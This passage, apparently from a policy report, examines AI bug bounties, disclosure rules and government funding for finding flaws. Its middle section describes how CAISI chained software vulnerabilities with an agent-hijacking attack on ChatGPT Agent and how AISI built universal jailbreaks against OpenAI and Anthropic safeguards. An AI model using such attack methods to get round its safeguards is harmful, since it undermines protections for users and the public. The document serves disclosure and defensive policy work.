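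Under the terms 0DIN (2026) updated in October, a finder can start with a short summary that names the affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and how much it is likely to pay. The finder can then decide whether to send the details, which 0DIN tries to validate within two weeks. If they agree on a contract, 0DIN pays within 30 days. The early answer removes much of the uncertainty finders face at companies with vague rules.

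The top reward is $15,000, for extracting a closed model's parameters. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists most jailbreaks at $500 to $1,000, although some can be rated high and earn up to $5,000. A $1,000 reward covers ten hours of work by a specialist who charges $100 an hour, so the programme suits someone who has already found a jailbreak better than someone deciding whether to spend weeks looking for one. A person with a universal biological jailbreak could earn far more from OpenAI or Anthropic, if either accepted them into its private programme.

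0DIN also relaxes the usual rule that only the first reporter gets paid. If several people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they split the reward. For a low-severity flaw, the second reporter gets 50% of the bounty and the third 20%. This lowers finders' risk of going unpaid, and it may suit jailbreaks especially because many people try the same techniques.

Mozilla backs the programme, and customers pay for products made from its findings. CyberSecTools, a directory of security products, lists a scanner, a feed of attack data and software that detects attacks. The scanner's free edition has six tests taken from the bounty and 179 contributed by the community. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* advertises a paid edition with nearly 500 tests based on findings that are not yet public.

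This arrangement brings in money from companies that want to protect their own AI products, so finders can get paid even when the developer refuses to pay. It also gives 0DIN a reason to keep findings secret, because early access is part of what it sells. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public findings (about 10%) and 832 hidden ones. Many of the hidden findings may still be dangerous, which would justify the secrecy. But 0DIN alone decides when a model flaw has been mitigated enough to publish, and outsiders can't tell how far its commercial interest affects that decision.

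It is also unclear how many of the flaws get fixed. Once 0DIN has a contract with the finder, it tries to contact the vendor and offers an overview. The vendor must opt in to receive the full report. For a flaw in an application, the vendor gets up to 120 days before publication. If 0DIN fails to reach the vendor in three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days.

A flaw in a model has no such deadline. Withholding a working jailbreak is sensible, but a developer that ignores finders' reports can then ignore 0DIN's too, without risking publication. 0DIN tells customers that vendors use its reports to patch their systems, and Mozilla implies that the six techniques in the free scanner no longer work as they did, but neither claim comes with a count of repairs. Even publication would not prove that a developer had acted on a report, because a flaw can also stop mattering when a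 newer model replaces the old one.

### What happened to huntr

Huntr once filled a different gap by paying for reports of flaws in open-source AI software. Adam Nygate founded the platform in 2020. Protect AI, a security company, bought it in 2023 and dedicated it to AI and machine learning. Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, acquired it in July 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *Get to know Adam Nygate* says huntr has been among the ten largest contributors to the US National Vulnerability Database every year since 2022. That suggests many recognised vulnerabilities were reported through huntr, but it doesn't show how many the projects fixed. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) found that huntr provided no way to tell how many of its reports were public.

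Huntr paid the finders, but volunteers at the affected projects still had to assess the reports. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects, never agreed to use the platform. It read huntr's reports only as a courtesy and eventually refused them. Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* says that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", and that huntr did not respond when told. Apache still accepts the same findings through its own unpaid channel if the finder first checks them against the project's security rules. A third party that pays for reports but not for the work of assessing them can therefore leave a project worse off, even when some of the reports are good.

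On 30 June 2026, Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software, partly to spare maintainers the work of handling them. It promised to process as many waiting reports as it could by the end of July. Any left after that would stay private, and their finders would not be paid. Keeping a report private stops attackers from reading it but doesn't fix the flaw, so the finder would have to send the report directly to the project.

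Huntr now runs contests in which people attack AI agents that it sets up itself. Its *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* gives a stockbroking assistant and a medical triage bot as examples. Software checks immediately whether an attack has succeeded, and the highest-ranked contestants win cash. This format avoids slow triage and arguments over severity, and contestants have permission to attack the target. The results are meant to help strengthen Prisma AIRS, a security product that Palo Alto Networks sells.

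But the agents exist only for the contest, so a successful attack does not identify a flaw in any product that people use. Palo Alto may use the lessons to improve its customers' defences, but other companies with the same weakness may learn nothing. Huntr still accepts ordinary reports about flaws in the file formats used to share models, which matter especially for open-weight models. It plans to turn that programme into a contest as well.

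## What governments already require and pay for

Governments already require agencies and manufacturers to handle vulnerability reports. They also pay hackers to test public systems, fund shared services such as the CVE list and security work on open-source software, and employ experts who attack commercial AI models. No government appears to run an ongoing programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in private companies' AI systems, although a few American and British projects have come close.

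### Duties to accept and report vulnerabilities

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (September 2020) required US federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy telling outsiders how to report flaws. Each agency had 180 days to publish a policy covering at least one internet-accessible system, and then had to keep adding systems until the policy covered all of them, by September 2022. National security systems and some military and intelligence systems are exempt. Five years after the directive, more than a third of AI vendors still had not published a way for outsiders to report flaws.

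The required terms are more generous to finders than those of many AI companies. An agency must accept anonymous reports and let the general public take part, not just vetted researchers or US citizens. It must promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research, and it may ask finders to stay silent only for a reasonable, limited time. Agencies must not submit the reports to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the US government decides whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it for its own use. Without that rule, finders might reasonably fear that the government would exploit a flaw instead of having it fixed.

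The directive does not require bounties. In July 2021 CISA opened a shared service that agencies can use for receiving vulnerability reports, according to its *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023). MeriTalk reports that by the end of 2023 the service had triaged over 12,000 submissions for 51 agency programmes. More than 2,400 were unique and valid, and the agencies had fixed nearly 2,000 of those.

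About one submission in five was therefore valid, close to the rate at Sophos, and agencies had fixed roughly four-fifths of the valid ones. These are good results for a mostly unpaid channel, though the totals may include vulnerabilities from paid events on the same platform. CISA's estimate of the savings is less convincing. MeriTalk gives an average of $4.45 million in potential costs for critical and severe vulnerabilities, which matches IBM's 2023 figure for the average cost of a data breach worldwide. It is probably a general figure, not a measurement of what these fixes saved.

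Dempsey suggested in 2021 that CISA state explicitly that the directive covers AI. Even without that statement, a chatbot on an agency's public website should be in scope, because the agency's policy has to cover all of its internet-accessible systems. A prompt injection that leaks citizens' data would easily meet the directive's definition of a vulnerability, but a biased answer that no attacker caused probably would not.

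If the chatbot runs on a company's model, the agency must make clear which parts outsiders may test. It must also tell CISA immediately about valid reports of new vulnerabilities in commercial software that are likely to affect others, and CISA will help it notify the vendor. The directive therefore gives finders an indirect way to report vulnerabilities to some AI companies, but only in products that an agency uses.

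The European Union places duties on the companies themselves. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product or when a severe incident affects its security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines:

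| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy | Within a month |

Manufacturers send each report once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national incident-response team, which normally shares it with its counterparts wherever the product is sold. A company that fails to report faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for missing the later deadlines.

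These duties do little for a researcher whose report a company ignores, because they depend on an attack. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a company need not report vulnerabilities it finds in routine testing unless there is evidence they have been exploited. The 24-hour clock starts only once the manufacturer has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that an attack or incident has occurred, so a researcher's message does not start it. Since nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak, Microsoft would probably not have had to report it even if the rules had been in force.

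The Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027 and should help finders more. Manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and will have to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

Whether the Act covers an AI product depends largely on how people access it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July. Software has to run on the user's side to count as a product, so a chatbot that people reach only through a browser would normally fall outside the Act. The same company's phone app could be covered. The servers behind the app could be covered too, if the company is responsible for them and the app could not perform one of its functions without them. The same leak from the same model might therefore have to be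 reported if it affected an app customer but not if it affected a browser customer.

Products that rely on someone else's model are harder to classify. A manufacturer must report an exploited vulnerability in a third-party component of its product, but a model on another company's servers may not count as part of the product. The law firm CMS argues that it makes little legal difference whether a business adds AI through a provider's API or uses an open-source model. The Act may not apply to the developer of an open-weight model if the developer earns no money from the model and the licence meets the Act's definition of free and open-source software.

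Jailbreaks fit the rules poorly because the definition of a severe incident concerns malicious code and the protection of sensitive data or functions, and a user who jailbreaks their own chatbot session may involve neither. The EU's AI Act also sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets products covered by both laws satisfy those requirements by meeting its own. The Commission has said only that it may issue guidance on how the two laws apply together.

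### Bounties on the government's own systems

The US government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, invited hackers to test five public websites in 2016, according to Federal News Network's *CISA platform helps agencies uncover more than 1,000 cyber vulnerabilities*. The Defense Department reported 138 valid vulnerabilities and a total cost of about $150,000, half of it paid to the finders. That is about $1,090 per vulnerability, including administration. Ash Carter, then defence secretary and the programme's sponsor, estimated that hiring a company to do similar work would have cost more than $1 million, but no one ran the two methods side by side.

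The Pentagon then opened a permanent channel for reporting vulnerabilities, which paid nothing. The *VDP 2021 Annual Report* from DC3, the department's cybercrime centre, says that Carter ordered the programme in October 2016 because of the bounty's success, and it started a month later. The department still ran occasional bounties, and other parts of the government copied the format.

| Bounty | Valid vulnerabilities | Paid to finders | Average reward |
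|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | 138 | About $75,000 | About $540 |
| Hack the Army, 2016 | 118 | About $100,000 | About $850 |
| Hack the Air Force, 2017 | 207 | Over $130,000 | About $630 |
| Hack DHS, 2022 | 235 | $329,900 | About $1,400 |

The best-documented recent case is Hack DHS, the Department of Homeland Security's bounty. According to SC Magazine, the department invited 726 researchers, who found vulnerabilities, 40 of them critical, in 13 systems. CISA's platform also supported a bounty for Log4Shell, set up within 36 hours of the flaw becoming public. A government can evidently organise a bounty quickly when it owns the systems and already has a contract with a platform.

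The averages are similar to those in private programmes, but they leave out the cost of triage and repair. They also depend on the condition of the systems, since hackers will find more flaws in a neglected website for the same money. The figures are good evidence that governments can recruit hackers at reasonable prices, but weak evidence of what the same money would find at a well-defended AI company.

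Congress has tried to extend this model to AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023*, archived by AGORA, would have given the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer 180 days to develop a bounty for the "foundational artificial intelligence products" the department was adopting. The bill also required defence contracts to allow for participation in the bounty. The government cannot legally authorise hackers to attack a company's model without the company's consent, but this clause could have solved that problem by making consent a condition of buying the product.

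The bill lapsed, but the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 included a similar provision. No results from a bounty under that provision appear to be public. The bill required the officer to develop a programme but only permitted him to carry it out, so he could have complied without ever running it. It also required a briefing to Congress within a year, but not a public report.

In January 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office opened the first of two "AI bias bounties", which paid outsiders to look for bias in AI, starting with openly available chatbots. This is probably the closest the US government has come to paying people to find flaws in privately developed AI. But the bounties were meant to help the Pentagon judge the risks of using such models, and a bounty on an open model can run without the developer agreeing to fix anything.

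A later exercise took a similar approach to military medicine. The department reported in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three language models and recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Most participants came from the military health system, so they were closer to staff testers than to independent bounty hunters. Their expertise probably made the findings more useful, since someone without medical training might not recognise a dangerous summary of a patient's notes. The total counts possible problems rather than confirmed flaws, so it is hard to compare with the valid reports from Hack the Pentagon.

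### Public money for other people's software

European governments have gone further than the United States in paying to find vulnerabilities in software they do not own. The EU's Free and Open Source Software Auditing project (EU-FOSSA) grew out of concern over Heartbleed, a severe vulnerability found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The project first audited the password manager KeePass and the Apache web server. From January 2019, the European Commission funded bounties on about 15 programs that its staff used, including the media player VLC and PuTTY, a tool for connecting to remote computers.

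In March 2019, PuTTY's developers fixed several vulnerabilities that they said were found through the EU bounty. In June, VLC's developers released a version that fixed 33 security problems, two of them severe, and said that the unusually high number was mostly due to the EU's funding. VLC is free and has no large company behind it, so its developers probably would not have paid for a search on this scale themselves.

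These results show that a government can pay people to find flaws in independent software and that repairs can follow, but not whether the bounties were the best use of the money. Attackers might not have found the flaws repaired in VLC for years, and the volunteers who wrote the fixes could have spent that time on other security work. A proper evaluation would compare the bounties with audits or paid maintenance on similar projects and account for the maintainers' hours.

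In a later round, in 2022, the Commission offered up to €5,000 for vulnerabilities in five open-source products, including LibreOffice and the social network Mastodon. Finders who also supplied a fix could earn a 20% bonus, worth up to €1,000. That is a fairly small payment for difficult work, but it encourages people to help the project instead of only adding to its queue of bug reports.

Germany focuses more on the maintainers. The Sovereign Tech Fund, which the government started in 2022 and is now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, pays to maintain open-source software that many other products depend on. Its Bug Resilience Program offers selected projects a bug bounty, a security audit and paid help with their code. This combination addresses Apache's complaint about huntr.

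Neither scheme transfers easily to a commercial AI model. Anyone can read open-source code, propose a patch and check whether the project has adopted it. Someone who jailbreaks a closed model cannot write the fix, so the government would have to rely on the developer for it. Open-source tools for building AI applications fit much better because they have the same shortage of paid staff and their vulnerabilities can affect many products at once.

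### Government testers and AI companies

The American and British governments have employed their own specialists to attack commercial models, rather than paying outsiders. These specialists, at CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK, work with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. Both companies published posts about this work in September 2025, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said the posts described concrete improvements in security.

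One collaboration concerned ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and use software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in the agent in July 2025. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

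CAISI's testers at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because other protections would block an attack. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving the report.

The case is a good argument for teams that understand both ordinary software and AI, since someone who knew only one might have dismissed the finding. It is weaker evidence that AI flaws are quick to fix. Two parts of the chain were conventional vulnerabilities, which a company can often patch quickly, and CAISI already had early access to the product and direct contact with OpenAI. By contrast, Aim Security waited about five months for Microsoft to finish repairing EchoLeak.

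AISI did more in-depth work on biological misuse, testing the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025 and meeting OpenAI's staff roughly once a week. It could examine unreleased safeguards, use versions of the models that refused less, and read the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters.

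By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers still found universal jailbreaks, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would therefore probably have caught an ordinary attacker and closed their account before they succeeded. AISI's special access let it find flaws that few real attackers would, so these results are hard to compare with those of a public contest.

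Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers to test, along with unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' live scores. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found prompt injections and universal jailbreaks, some before release and some after. In response to one jailbreak, the company redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking that one example. This is further evidence that companies can act on reports of jailbreaks.

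Anthropic thinks public bounties and government testing complement each other, because bounties bring in many varied reports and specialist teams find subtle attacks that take deep knowledge of the system. This seems reasonable, but the government institutes' success may come as much from the access Anthropic gave them as from their expertise. An outside biologist with the same documents and filter scores might also find subtle attacks.

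AISI has continued this kind of testing. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of GPT-5.5 in which its testers developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. According to *Policy Pulse*, this took six hours of expert effort. That gives some idea of the work an attack requires, but it's a poor guide to how long a less experienced person would need.

The companies themselves supplied most of the published detail on the 2025 work. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaborations but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. None of these accounts gives the cost of the testing, so outsiders cannot calculate a price per vulnerability to compare with Hack the Pentagon's. The agreements are also voluntary, and someone who finds a leak in a small company's product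 gains nothing from them.

AISI has also offered bounties, but for designing evaluations instead of reporting flaws. In late 2024 it invited outsiders to propose new tests of dangerous capabilities, as well as software that helps models act as agents. Its staff also helped judge the Gray Swan challenge, a contest to find weaknesses in AI agents. But such a contest runs for a limited time on targets the organisers choose, and gives people who find flaws in other companies' products no general right to be paid.

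### The services everyone shares

Much of the public money for disclosure pays for coordination, including US funding for CERT/CC and the CVE programme. In April 2025, when MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire, the US government extended it by only 11 months. That month, a group of the programme's supporters launched the CVE Foundation as an alternative organisation to run it, and several other governments and dozens of companies have pledged support, according to *Policy Pulse*.

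In mid-February 2026, *Policy Pulse* again raised concerns about the contract, which had 30 days left. The programme evidently survived that deadline too, because CISA presented plans to improve it in September. But a budget decision in one country could still disrupt these identifiers, which organisations all over the world rely on. Several governments could share the cost, although they would then have to agree on who controls the list.

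NIST has already cut back another public service, the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and technical details to CVE entries. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting and those in software the federal government uses or other critical software. It no longer plans to process roughly 29,000 older entries, and it does not routinely give the rest its own severity score.

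In June, CISA (2026) made a similar choice about repairs when it told federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer less dangerous ones. Both decisions are sensible responses to a growing backlog, but a flaw in a little-known AI tool may now get a CVE identifier without a severity score from NIST. Users would then have to rely on whatever rating came with the report, which may be the vendor's own.

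## Should governments pay for disclosure

Governments pay to receive and catalogue vulnerability reports and to test a few companies' models, but they mostly leave private buyers to reward outsiders who find flaws in commercial AI products. The usual argument for changing this is that a company gets only part of the benefit when it finds and fixes a flaw, so it will probably buy less testing than the public needs.

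### Why vendors may buy too little testing

Suppose, using invented figures, that a flaw in an email assistant would cost its vendor $20,000 to find and fix. If attackers used it, the vendor would lose $5,000 in refunds, while its customers and the people who write to them would lose $100,000. Fixing the flaw would prevent $105,000 of harm but leave the vendor $15,000 worse off.

The people at risk could in principle share the cost, but the repair protects everyone, so each does better by letting the others pay, and it is hard to collect money from them all. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Zrahia argues that it can justify public action on software because an attack on one product can spread to many organisations. His example is the 2020 SolarWinds incident, which affected governments and businesses worldwide.

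Customers could also reward careful vendors by paying more for secure products, but they usually can't tell which products are secure. Zrahia cites Böhme, who compares this to a "lemon market", where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. A vendor that spends more on testing therefore can't charge more, and a competitor that spends less can undercut it.

The argument may be stronger for AI when the victims are not customers. Patrick Levermore's *AI Safety Bounties* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) describes AI safety as a public good and suggests that independent organisations may have to run safety bounties with philanthropic or public money. One person he consulted disagreed, saying companies already had enough reason to prevent misuse. Levermore guesses that market pressure will lead companies to take some precautions but fewer than society needs, as he thinks it does with leaks from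 biological laboratories.

Nobody seems to have measured this gap for AI, and it probably varies a lot. Anthropic lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales over a jailbreak it considered minor, so a leading developer has strong private reasons to look for jailbreaks. A small operator whose failures never reach the news has much weaker reasons.

Even if the gap is large, it doesn't follow that taxpayers should fill it. In the example above, a law that made the vendor compensate everyone harmed would also make the repair worthwhile. Zrahia notes that the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy aimed to shift liability onto the organisations that provide products and services. But liability works badly when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular flaw, or when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Both could be true of a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. A bounty, by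 contrast, pays for the discovery of a flaw before anyone gets hurt.

### What public money could add

Governments could pay for reports of flaws that nobody else will pay for. More than a third of AI vendors have no channel for reports, several open-source projects have stopped paying for them, and no company may prioritize a flaw that affects many companies. Piao and colleagues mention researchers who reported the same weakness in various commercial language-processing models and received little response.

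A public funder could also offer finders better terms than AI companies' private bounties do. It could pass the report to every affected vendor, ask the finder to stay silent for a fixed period, and then let the finder publish a general description. Finders would no longer have to choose between getting paid and warning a second company.

Public funding would not guarantee openness. Levermore worries that any bounty with strict secrecy rules could do harm, because people who would have posted a jailbreak publicly may submit it privately instead. Akash Wasil told him that public testing of Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, caused very little harm and got policymakers interested in AI risks. Levermore wants judges to publish submissions by default and to explain publicly when they withhold one as too dangerous. A government could adopt that rule more easily than a company, since the published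 flaws would not be in its own products.

Another possible benefit is independence. Adam Gleave told Levermore that one of the greatest strengths of bounties was that they avoided the bad incentives of other kinds of testing, such as when employees judge their own company's work. The benefit is larger if someone other than the company judges the reports. Levermore thinks government control could make the results more credible and help officials learn how to test and regulate AI.

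### Calls for public bounties

In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues wrote in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists that few had kept the promise. They called on Congress to create "algorithmic bug bounties" for AI safety and a way to report flaws that would work like a helpline. They argued that even small rewards could achieve a lot, because thousands of researchers can demonstrate such flaws.

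The draft law attached to the memo is much narrower. It would have extended the Pentagon's existing AI bounty from security vulnerabilities to "unsafe model behaviors", a term it does not define. The bounty would have covered only models that the Defense Department was adopting. Like the earlier provision, the draft required officials to develop the programme but not to run it, and the work depended on funding from Congress.

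In Levermore's preferred design for a safety bounty, an independent organisation or a government defines dangerous capabilities in advance and pays members of the public who show that a model has them. He also suggests two kinds of bounty for AI companies to run, one open to everyone and judged by experts, the other limited to trusted testers with extra access.

| | Public tests for set capabilities | Open contest judged by experts | Trusted testers |
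|---|---|---|---|
| Who could run it | An independent organisation, government or bounty platform | The AI company, perhaps with a platform | The AI company, perhaps with a platform |
| Top reward | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Duration | Ongoing | Ongoing | Limited |

Levermore estimated that a trial would cost $50,000 to $500,000 and take one to six months of full-time work. These sums are small for a government, but a single reward at the top of his scale would be twice the budget of the most expensive trial. A public programme that offered such a reward would need a reserve, or a sponsor willing to pay if someone unexpectedly earned it.

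He had serious doubts about the idea. He expected safety bounties to work less well than software bounties because AI flaws are harder to fix quickly, and he thought a single submission was unlikely to make a system much safer. OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest supports his caution. It drew 1,500 entries and gave 20 winners $500 each in credits for OpenAI's models. One researcher told him that no entry had taught the company anything valuable, though some gave more examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and wanted future entrants to send several examples of the same problem.

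Levermore was also unsure whether bounties would stay beneficial as models became more capable. Participants looking for a dangerous capability might cause an accident or spread harmful knowledge, so he recommended trials, annual safety reviews, and ending the bounties if the risk became too great. Alex Rice of HackerOne replied that well-resourced criminals would probably find the same weaknesses, and that bounties make it more likely that someone well-intentioned finds them first. That reply is more convincing for a jailbreak that many people could find than for one that takes rare expertise.

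His report predates most of the AI companies' current programmes. Those programmes have shown that a company can fix some jailbreaks quickly and keep the most dangerous tests private, but they have produced little evidence about his preferred design, in which someone other than the company pays.

Zrahia compares bounties with two other approaches a government could support: secure development, which includes hiring testers to look for flaws before attackers do, and buying zero-day vulnerabilities. He rates each approach on how well it finds flaws and how well it treats the people who find them.

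| | Secure development and testing | State purchase of zero-days | Bug bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vulnerabilities found | Medium | Low | Medium to high |
| Quality of vulnerabilities | Medium to high | High | Low to high |
| Economic efficiency | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ease of reporting | High | Low | High |
| Legal safety for the finder | High | Medium | High |
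| Reliability of payment | High | Low to medium | High |

Zrahia concludes that bounties have the greatest overall effect and recommends that governments encourage or require them. He says that the ratings are his own judgement and that no precise objective measure exists, but they are still a useful checklist. He does not treat the three policies as alternatives, since a government could pursue all of them.

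The comparison supports public payment less than it first appears to. Zrahia rates bounties in general, most of which companies fund, and leaves open how a government should promote them. None of his six criteria measures whether anyone fixes the flaw. Adding that criterion would probably favor secure development most, because the people who find the flaws already work for the company that has to fix them.

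### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Several recent proposals emphasize coordinating reports more than paying for them, partly because one jailbreak can work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks year-round and verify each submitter's identity. Outside specialists would help grade reports against a standard that all the leading developers helped write. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay them a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how long each model's flaws took to fix. It could also host shared data for training filters.

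This plan would use a single institution to address most of the complaints about private bounties. But the identity check could exclude people who fear retaliation, because they may only report anonymously. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports but pay only people it has vetted.

CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, wants the US government to do the coordinating. After the Fable 5 episode it proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up a permanent process for jailbreak reports. Officials would reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models, grade the risk, share the findings within government and authorise publication. CNAS would grade jailbreaks on four questions:

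- How wide a range of prompts does the jailbreak work on?
- Does it work only in a single exchange, or also in long conversations and autonomous tasks?
- How dangerous is the information or behaviour it unlocks?
- How many people can obtain or reproduce it?

The government's response would depend on the grade. The developer might only have to patch a minor jailbreak, while for a severe one the government might restrict the model to verified users or cut off public access. CNAS also suggests protecting the likely targets, for instance by strengthening computer systems against a newly available kind of attack. A graded response would have been more orderly than the sudden export controls on Fable 5.

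CNAS does not propose paying finders, so its process would help once a report arrives but would do little to make anyone look for jailbreaks. An earlier proposal by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) has the same limit. They want a clearinghouse that would receive mandatory or voluntary reports of evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities, and alert people who can defend against them. This could be useful even when the developer has no flaw to fix.

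The US government has since created a clearinghouse for a related purpose. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to form one for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes participation voluntary for companies. In July the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, had begun accepting and prioritising vulnerabilities, using existing government powers and resources.

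Gold Eagle mainly handles the many ordinary software vulnerabilities that AI has helped people find, rather than flaws in AI models. It validates reports, removes duplicates and sends qualifying reports to VINCE, CISA's platform for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. A jailbreak would not obviously qualify. Gold Eagle also offers finders no reward, although Trump's order told officials to look for existing grant money that could go to people developing AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities.

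Outsiders have received Gold Eagle cautiously. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the initiative could help organisations decide what to patch first. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them, and that the government had not explained at launch how it would protect sensitive data. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider, before taking part, how the government will handle liability and confidentiality.

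Gold Eagle could still make a clearinghouse for AI flaws easier to build. VINCE belongs to the Carnegie Mellon University institute that runs CERT/CC, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say FLARE-AI can route reports directly into CERT/CC's process. Finders therefore already have a common reporting form, and a coordinator with decades of experience could receive their reports. The clearinghouse would still need specialists who can judge a biological or cyber jailbreak, an agreement with the developers, and money for finders.

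### Paying for what companies should buy

One objection to public bounties is that AI companies should pay for their own testing. If taxpayers reward someone for finding a flaw in a profitable company's chatbot, the company gets a free service. Public bounties would be hard to defend for flaws in OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems, since both companies already pay for some jailbreaks and could pay for more.

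The objection is weaker for open-source tools with no income and for flaws that affect many companies at once. A government could restrict its rewards to these cases, or pay first and recover the money through a fee on the companies involved. The fee would need legislation, which takes time. According to Zrahia, Libicki of the research organisation RAND thinks governments could speed up the search for software vulnerabilities with modest funding and no new laws. This supports starting a small public programme, but not continuing to pay rewards on behalf of companies that can afford them.

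Public bounties might also displace private ones. If a government spent $1 million on rewards and companies responded by cutting theirs by $600,000, the total would rise by only $400,000. Without such a programme, there is no direct evidence about how companies would react.

A rule against paying for anything a private bounty covers would prevent the simplest form of displacement. But it would also reward companies for narrowing their bounties, since a developer that stopped paying for jailbreaks could expect the government to start. Charging each company a fee based on the number of valid reports about its products would remove that advantage, because the company would pay either way. The government would also have to avoid outbidding private programmes for the same few specialists. Google may have drawn researchers away from competitors when it raised its top rewards.

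### Getting the flaw fixed

A government can buy a report without being able to make anyone act on it. This problem is worst with the vendors that a government would most want to reach through a public bounty, because a company that ignores free reports may also ignore paid ones. Such a company also has not agreed to the testing, so finders could face lawsuits or lose their accounts. Levermore advises anyone planning a bounty on another developer's system to get a separate assessment of the legal risks.

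The government could pay only for flaws in products whose vendors have agreed to take part and repair what people find. That would solve the problem of legal risk to researchers and most of the problem of getting flaws repaired, but it would leave out vendors that do not respond. If the programme covers every vendor, it needs a legal safe harbour and another way to press vendors to make repairs. Public buyers could refuse products with serious unrepaired flaws, or a regulator could set deadlines.

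Knowing about a flaw can help the government even if the vendor hasn't fixed it. The government can warn users, disconnect the product from its own systems, or tell other companies to check for the same weakness. It shouldn't make the finder's reward depend on whether the vendor fixes the flaw, which the finder cannot control.

There is also a case for spending the money on repair instead. HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* says the difficulty is now checking, prioritising and fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them. HackerOne sells services to organisations that receive reports, so it has an interest in this view, but others share it. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who calls for faster repairs, large-scale coordinated patching and sustained investment in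 automated repair.

As with private bounties, this argument is stronger for ordinary software than for AI models. A public programme for open-source AI tools could pay both the finder and the maintainer, as Germany does by combining bounties with paid help.

### Weak reports and planted flaws

Any public programme that offers cash will attract machine-written reports, as private ones have. The usual defences, such as deposits, limits on newcomers and required demonstrations, would work for a government too. But a public agency may find it harder than a company to exclude people, since it would need fair rules and a way to appeal. Oyama and colleagues warn that strict rules can also drive away good finders. A sensible compromise would be to let anyone report a flaw for free and add conditions only for people who want a reward.

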